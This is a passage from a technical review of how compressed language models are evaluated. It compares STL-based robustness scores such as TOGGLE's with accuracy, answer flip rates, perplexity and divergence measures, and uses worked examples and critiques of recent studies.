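The STL method learns from labelled answers, while the average token probability is used without fitting. A fair control would fit α and β to the same labels, with the average in place of the robustness score. This would correct the average's scale without using information about how confidence changes during reasoning. The January 2026 paper does not include this control. A July 2026 revision added sequence classifiers, but these test whether other ways of learning from the signal work as well as STL.

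The AUROC is a partial substitute for the missing control, because rescaling the average would not change it. In each cell below, the first figure is for average token probability and the second for adapted STL:

| Model | SciQ | CLadder | Mathematics | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.505, 0.521 | 0.718, 0.735 | 0.800, 0.777 | 0.536, 0.650 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.551, 0.581 | 0.644, 0.667 | 0.821, 0.836 | 0.548, 0.661 |
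| Llama 3 | 0.529, 0.557 | 0.507, 0.519 | 0.511, 0.569 | 0.567, 0.586 |

STL has the higher AUROC in 11 of 12 cases, but in 8 of them the gain is 0.03 or less. On CLadder, Qwen3's ECE fell from 0.200 to 0.035, but its AUROC rose by only 0.017. Rescaling the average could probably have achieved most of that fall in ECE.

The gains of 0.11 on BBH with Qwen3 and Gemma are the best evidence for the formulas. The version with fixed parameters achieves almost the same AUROC there (0.643 and 0.657), so the gains do not depend on the hypernetwork's use of the question. But they don't prove that the order of the steps matters, because "never low" and "eventually low" depend only on the lowest value in the signal, wherever it occurs. BBH also mixes many kinds of task, so the formulas may partly detect the kind of task.

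Other studies suggest that confidence does change differently in correct and incorrect answers. *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) divided each reasoning trace into ten equal parts and compared the average confidence in each. Confidence rose towards the end of correct traces, but rose less or fell in incorrect ones.

A difference between group averages may still add little to the prediction for a single answer. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *STEP* with a different signal. They cut a model's reasoning off after each step, prompted it for an answer, and recorded the probability of its final answer. With Qwen2.5-7B on four multiple-choice benchmarks, the plain average of these probabilities had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.84. Giving more weight to later steps raised it by only 0.004 to 0.008. The choice of signal mattered far more, since the entropy of the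 model's output, a standard measure of uncertainty, reached only 0.54 to 0.59 on the same benchmarks.

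## Robustness scores compared with accuracy and other averages

Accuracy is a special case of a satisfaction rate. If a model gives one answer per question, each trace has a single step. When r means "the answer is correct", the specification is r itself, because "always r" and "eventually r" mean the same thing on a one-step trace. The satisfaction rate is the share of prompts whose traces satisfy r, which in this case is the share of correct answers.

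If r is only true or false, robustness scores add nothing to accuracy. With +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, a model with 80% accuracy has a mean score of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Its worst-case robustness is −1, as it is for any model that makes a mistake. The scores become more informative if the evaluator replaces r with m > 0, where m is the probability of the correct option minus that of the best alternative. For a model that picks its most probable option, the satisfaction rate is still the accuracy, but the score now distinguishes a confident answer from a narrow one.

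### What separates the two measures

TOGGLE's robustness scores differ from accuracy in three other ways as well:

| Choice | Accuracy | TOGGLE's robustness score |
|---|---|---|
| How to combine prompts | Mean | Minimum |
| How to score one result | Right or wrong | Margin from a threshold |
| What to compare the model with | The correct answer | The original model |
| Which part of the output to check | The final answer | Every token |

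An evaluator can make each of these choices separately. Mao and colleagues, for example, compute margins over a whole response but test them against correct answers. If a robustness score shows a problem that accuracy does not, any one of the four choices may be the reason, and only the last requires a sequence.

### Ten questions and four changed answers

Suppose a model correctly answers questions 1 to 8 of a ten-question test, and its compressed copy correctly answers questions 3 to 10. Both have an accuracy of 80%. For each question, let o mean that the original is right and k that the copy is right. One reference-relative specification, o → k, requires the copy to be right whenever the original is right. A stricter one, o ↔ k, also requires the copy to be wrong whenever the original is wrong.

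| Questions | Original | Compressed | o → k | o ↔ k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | right | wrong | violated | violated |
| 3–8 | right | right | holds | holds |
| 9–10 | wrong | right | holds | violated |

The first specification flags only the two losses, and the second flags all four changes. TOGGLE's factual accuracy formula is one-sided like o → k, because a higher probability for the correct token can only raise the score. Its coherence formula is two-sided, so if the copy raises the probability of the right answer to question 9 from 0.1 to 0.9, the coherence score is −0.28, as in the earlier two-token example, even though the answer has improved.

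If two models both have 80% accuracy, one can be right where the other is wrong on at most 40% of questions. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) derive the limits in *The Illusion of Equivalency*. If both models have accuracy α, the share of questions that both get right is between 2α − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and α. When α is at least 50%, the share that only one model gets right is therefore at most 2(1 − α). This limit falls to 10% for two models with 95% accuracy, so models with equal accuracy can differ less in which questions they get right when that accuracy is high.

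Even o ↔ k misses some changes. If the right answer is A, the original answers B and the copy answers C, the specification holds because both are wrong. For this reason, *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (2026) checks agreement between predictions separately from correctness in its exhaustive test of a tiny network with nine quantized weights and 125 possible inputs.

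Conversely, a compressed model can violate the specification with no change in accuracy. Suppose the original and compressed models both solve a problem in 200 tokens and reach the right answer, but at one token the compressed model reverses a 0.9-to-0.1 preference between two synonyms, like "big" and "large" in the earlier example. The coherence score for the trace is again −0.28. TOGGLE would reject the compressed model because of this one token, even if it answered every question in the dataset correctly.

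### Perplexity

Developers often report perplexity alongside accuracy. It measures how well a model predicts a fixed text:

perplexity = exp(−average of log P(correct token)).

Lower perplexity is better. Because perplexity averages over tokens, a gain on one token can cancel a loss on another. If the original model gives two correct tokens probabilities of 0.40 and 0.40, and the compressed model gives them 0.20 and 0.80, both models have a perplexity of 2.5. Under TOGGLE's factual accuracy formula, the first token scores 0.20/0.40 − 0.70 = −0.20, which is a violation.

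In *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues compared the log-probabilities that original and compressed models gave each token of Wikipedia text. The compressed models' values looked like the originals' with symmetric noise added, which leaves the average unchanged. The researchers caution that noise may be only an analogy for what compression does.

### Answers that change under compression

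Dutta and colleagues also measured how often compression changes a model's answers. They tested chat versions of Llama 2 and Yi, with 6 to 70 billion parameters, and counted "flips", answers that changed from right to wrong or wrong to right. Across six quantization schemes and seven benchmarks, accuracy stayed within about 2 percentage points of the original model's, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only one scheme, which stored weights in 8 bits and kept the rest of the computation at 16 bits, caused almost no flips.

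They leave out changes from one wrong answer to another. Including them would raise the counts on multiple-choice tests by another 20–40%.

Gains and losses nearly balance, even though any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while a random change to a wrong answer on a four-option test has only about a one-in-three chance of making it right. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to the gap in probability between a model's top two options. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the gap averaged 0.758 when Llama 2 70B was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. Smaller gaps are easier to overturn, so wrong answers change more often. With one 4-bit scheme, 5.0% of the model's right answers changed, compared with 13.2% of its wrong ones.

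At these rates, if a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, 30 of its right answers become wrong and about 53 of its wrong answers change. If half of those 53 become right, accuracy falls by only about 0.4 points, even though about 56 answers switch between right and wrong.

*One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) reports that Proskurina and colleagues found a similar pattern in confidence. Four-bit quantization lowered the probability of the right answer most on questions where the original model was already unsure. The paper therefore treats disagreement between two quantized copies on a single question as a possible sign that the answer is wrong.

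Harder tasks had more flips. On GSM8K, where models work through several steps to reach a number, the 8-bit and 4-bit versions made with one method had a flip rate of 12–30%. The rate on trivia questions was 2–4%.

### Newer evaluations

Rababah and colleagues compressed four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to between 8 and 2 bits and measured "correctness agreement", the share of questions a model answers correctly both before and after compression. On Winogrande, a test of pronoun resolution, Vicuna-7B scored 52% both before compression and at 6 bits, but it answered only 29.4% of questions correctly both times. Compression therefore changed 22.6% of all answers from right to wrong and another 22.6% from wrong to right.

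This is a weak example of damage, because most of the changes are probably changed guesses. Winogrande has two options per question, so guessing gives 50%. Two models that guessed independently and each scored 52% would both be right on about 27% of questions.

The study has other problems:

- It describes an agreement of 68.2% as a 31.8% flip rate, which counts questions that both versions got wrong. Its own accuracy figures imply that about 15% of the answers flipped.
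- On ARC, a set of science questions, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B falls from 81.1% to 64.2% at 8 bits and then stays at about 64% down to 3 bits. Eight-bit storage normally does the least harm, so the original and compressed models may have run under different test conditions.
- For Mistral on ARC at 8 bits, the published accuracy and agreement imply a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.56, but the paper gives 0.75.

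Some answers also change without any compression. According to *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), Blagojevich and Sunderland measure how many answers change when someone restarts the software, runs the model in a different program or groups the inputs differently, and attribute only the changes beyond that level to quantization.

Averages over benchmarks can conceal losses too. Von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UNICOMP*, tested seven compression methods on more than 40 datasets. They divide a compressed model's accuracy by the original's on each benchmark and average the ratios within a category. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B:

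| Method | Knowledge retained | Reasoning retained |
|---|---|---|
| GPTQ, 4-bit weights | 99.92% | 81.20% |
| AWQ, 4-bit weights | 99.78% | 87.41% |
| Wanda, half the weights removed | 83.66% | 40.15% |
| Minitron-Depth, half the layers removed, then retrained | 92.25% | 46.96% |

Testing only knowledge would make GPTQ look almost lossless. The reasoning figure also averages unequal losses. GPTQ kept 93% of the original model's accuracy on GSM8K but only 66% on MATH-500, a harder set of math problems, where accuracy fell from 30.2% to 19.8%. The loss also depends on the model, since GPTQ retained 99.12% of reasoning performance on Qwen 2.5 7B.

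Ordinary accuracy figures show these losses once the evaluator separates the benchmarks, but they don't show changed answers within one benchmark. In the ten-question example, the retained accuracy is 80/80, or 100%, even though four answers changed. Flip rates are also averages, but the evaluator compares the two models on each question before averaging, so gains can't cancel losses. The evaluator can therefore find the four changes without a minimum or a temporal operator.

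### Changed tokens

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Almeida Felicio, 2026) compared 19 models with 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies. At each position, the study gave each model and its altered copy the same prefix and recorded whether their most probable tokens differed. It then tested which measure of divergence best indicates the share of changed tokens.

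Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. Its average over a text was close to the share of changed tokens, so an average of 2% means that about 2% of the tokens change. The ratio of the share of changed tokens to average total variation had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. On computer code, the ratio fell to about 0.91 for one new model.

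Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the measure most reports use, is harder to interpret. For small changes it grows with the square of the disturbance, so a few badly affected tokens can dominate its average. An average of 0.01 over 100 tokens can come from a divergence of 0.01 at every token, which can change many close choices, or from a divergence of 1 at a single token, which can change only that token. When Almeida Felicio compared copies of different models on different texts, the copy with more changed tokens had the lower KL divergence in 10.8% of pairs and the lower total variation in 1.3%. Among copies of one model tested on one text, KL divergence ranked almost every pair correctly.

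The Jensen-Shannon divergence in TOGGLE's coherence formula has nearly the same weakness when averaged. TOGGLE avoids this by applying its threshold to each token, but in the example above, a worst-case score would then penalise the text with one changed token more than the text with many.

Almeida Felicio also proves that the most probable token can change only if the total variation at that position is at least half the original's margin δ, the gap between its two most probable tokens. This suggests a specification with a stronger guarantee than TOGGLE's coherence formula:

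G(δ/2 − TV > 0).

If the requirement holds at every position of a text that the original model generated with greedy decoding, the compressed model would generate exactly the same text. The requirement is very strict, since it fails wherever the original model's top two tokens are almost equally likely, but a positive score is easy to interpret.

### TOGGLE's average preservation score

Khalil and Hoque use both a minimum and an average, which they call Average Property Preservation. TOGGLE's Strict, Optimal and Relaxed configurations all pass the same worst-case test, but their average preservation scores are about 99%, 95% and 85%.

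The two measures can rank models in opposite ways. Suppose the threshold for cosine similarity is 0.70:

| Similarity over 100 steps | Average | Robustness score | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 at every step | 85% | +0.15 | yes |
| 0.99 at 99 steps, 0.71 at one | 99% | +0.01 | yes |
| 0.99 at 99 steps, 0.69 at one | 99% | −0.01 | no |

Each prompt's preservation score is capped at 1, so a gain on one prompt cannot offset a loss on another. In the ten-question example, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, this method gives 80%, while the ratio of accuracies gives 100%.

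As explained earlier, the published coherence term is zero for almost any change. Even if the other three properties were fully preserved, the average over all four would then be at most 75%, so none of the three selected configurations could have reached its target under the printed formula. The targets would be attainable if Khalil and Hoque used 1 minus the divergence instead.

### Temporal logic applied to accuracy

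TOGGLE builds on earlier work that applied STL to accuracy. *Energy-efficient DNN Inference on Approximate Accelerators Through Formal Property Exploration* (Spantidi, Zervakis and colleagues, 2022) studies image classifiers on chips that save energy by multiplying inexactly. It splits a test set into batches and treats each batch as one step of a signal. The value d at each step is the batch's accuracy with exact arithmetic minus its accuracy with inexact arithmetic.

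One study tested existing methods on 10,000 images in 100 batches. The classifier ResNet44 lost only 1 percentage point of accuracy on average, but one batch lost 10 points, and more than 20% of the batches that got worse lost over 5. ResNet56 also lost 1 point on average, and its worst batch lost 16.

To rule out such results, they combine three requirements:

- d is at most 5 points in at least 80% of the batches that got worse.
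- d is at most 15 points in every batch.
- The average of d is at most 1 point.

The first requirement uses a relaxed "always", which has to hold for only a stated share of the steps. The third puts an average inside the specification, so an evaluator can limit both the average and the worst case. A search program then looks for the greatest energy saving that satisfies all three requirements. In one run, its fifth attempt put 84% of the weights in the least exact mode and violated every requirement. By the fiftieth attempt, it had found a setting that satisfied them all.

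A batch is an arbitrary unit, however. If the ten questions are split into two batches in their original order, the compressed model loses 40 points on questions 1–5 and gains 40 on questions 6–10. If each batch instead contains one loss and one gain, the model's accuracy doesn't change on either batch. The results of these formulas therefore depend on how the evaluator groups the items, though not on the order of the batches.

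Chance also produces bad batches. Suppose inexact arithmetic randomly turns an average of 8 right answers wrong and 7 wrong answers right per 100 images. About one batch in 70 would lose at least 10 points of accuracy, and about 22% of the batches that got worse would lose over 5. That is very close to the result for ResNet44, so its bad batches need not contain especially vulnerable images. A loss of 16 points would occur in only about 1% of such tests, so chance is a poor explanation for ResNet56's result.

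*Automated Energy-Efficient DNN Compression under Fine-Grain Accuracy Constraints* (Spantidi and Anagnostopoulos, 2023) extended the approach to pruning and quantization. Khalil and Hoque cite that paper as the inspiration for preserving about 70% of the original model's behaviour. A limit on lost accuracy requires correct labels, but three of TOGGLE's four formulas use only the original model's output and internal states. TOGGLE can therefore check text that has no correct labels, but the check is no longer directly linked to task performance.

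### Human ratings and task success

Khalil and Hoque don't compare their robustness scores with task accuracy or human ratings, so their experiment can't show whether a higher score means more coherent text, better recall or fewer false statements. Mao and colleagues do test robustness scores against correct answers, but their scores describe a model's confidence. In most cases, their formulas ranked answers only slightly better than average confidence did.

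Evidence from related measures suggests that a model's closeness to the original model is an unreliable guide to task success. Almeida Felicio compared two pruning methods on Gemma 3 4B at the same average divergence and nearly the same share of changed tokens. Magnitude pruning lowered GSM8K accuracy by 33.3 points, while Wanda raised it by 4.8. TOGGLE also uses magnitude pruning. Its formulas use other measures and take a minimum rather than an average, so this result doesn't refute them, but it is a reason to check accuracy directly.

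Dutta and colleagues looked for a link between flips and the quality of longer answers. They used GPT-4 to score answers out of ten on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. The original Llama 2 70B scored 7.43, and its six compressed versions scored 6.80 to 7.23. Dutta and colleagues treat the lower scores as evidence of damage.

The evidence is limited because noise in the judging could explain much of the loss for the 70B model. One compressed version of the 13B model scored 0.35 above its original, and Dutta and colleagues attribute gains of this kind to such noise. The 8-bit scheme that caused almost no flips also lost 0.21 points on the 70B model, and all six losses depend on the same score for the original. Dutta and colleagues also read the answers and found more mistakes and ignored instructions in those from the compressed versions, though they describe this check as subjective.

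They also found that flips and KL divergence rank compressed models almost identically on MMLU, with a rank correlation of 0.981. But both measure distance from the original model, so their agreement doesn't show that either predicts quality.

In *UNICOMP*, von Rad and colleagues compared their automatic judges with human labels on 200 answers, a kind of check that TOGGLE lacks. GPT-4o agreed with the human labels 97% of the time, and a classifier for harmful responses agreed 91% of the time. A similar test for STL would measure whether robustness scores rank several dozen models, compressed with different methods, in the same order as human ratings or task accuracy. It should also include a simpler measure, such as the flip rate, to establish whether the formulas add anything.

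### The case for averages

An average is stable. One question with a faulty answer key changes accuracy on a 1,000-question test by at most 0.1 points, but it can determine the worst-case score for the whole dataset. The uncertainty of an average is also easy to calculate. If two models differ in whether they answer correctly on 10% of the 1,000 questions, chance alone can move the difference in their accuracy by about 2 points either way, at 95% confidence. A worst-case score has no simple margin of error, and it tends to fall as the evaluator adds prompts.

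Accuracy is also easier to compare across models. A score of 80% on a fixed test means the same thing for a compressed copy, its original and an unrelated model. A reference-relative score uses a different standard for each original. A worst-case score of −0.05 doesn't show how many times the model failed.

Dutta and colleagues accept that accuracy may be enough when the real task closely resembles the benchmark. They describe flips as a warning that behaviour has changed, which may or may not do visible harm. In the ten-question example, the original and compressed models are equally good for a company that needs 80% of its questions answered correctly and doesn't mind which ones, but not for a company that has built software around the original's answers to questions 1 and 2.

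Even when the goal is agreement with the original, an average can be the right measure. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and a larger model checks them. This saves time when the two agree. One disagreement slows generation only slightly, so a worst-case score would be nearly useless. Almeida Felicio tested 12 pairs of models in working software and used average total variation to predict how often the larger model would accept a drafted token. With greedy decoding, the predictions were off by 1.1–2.4% on average.
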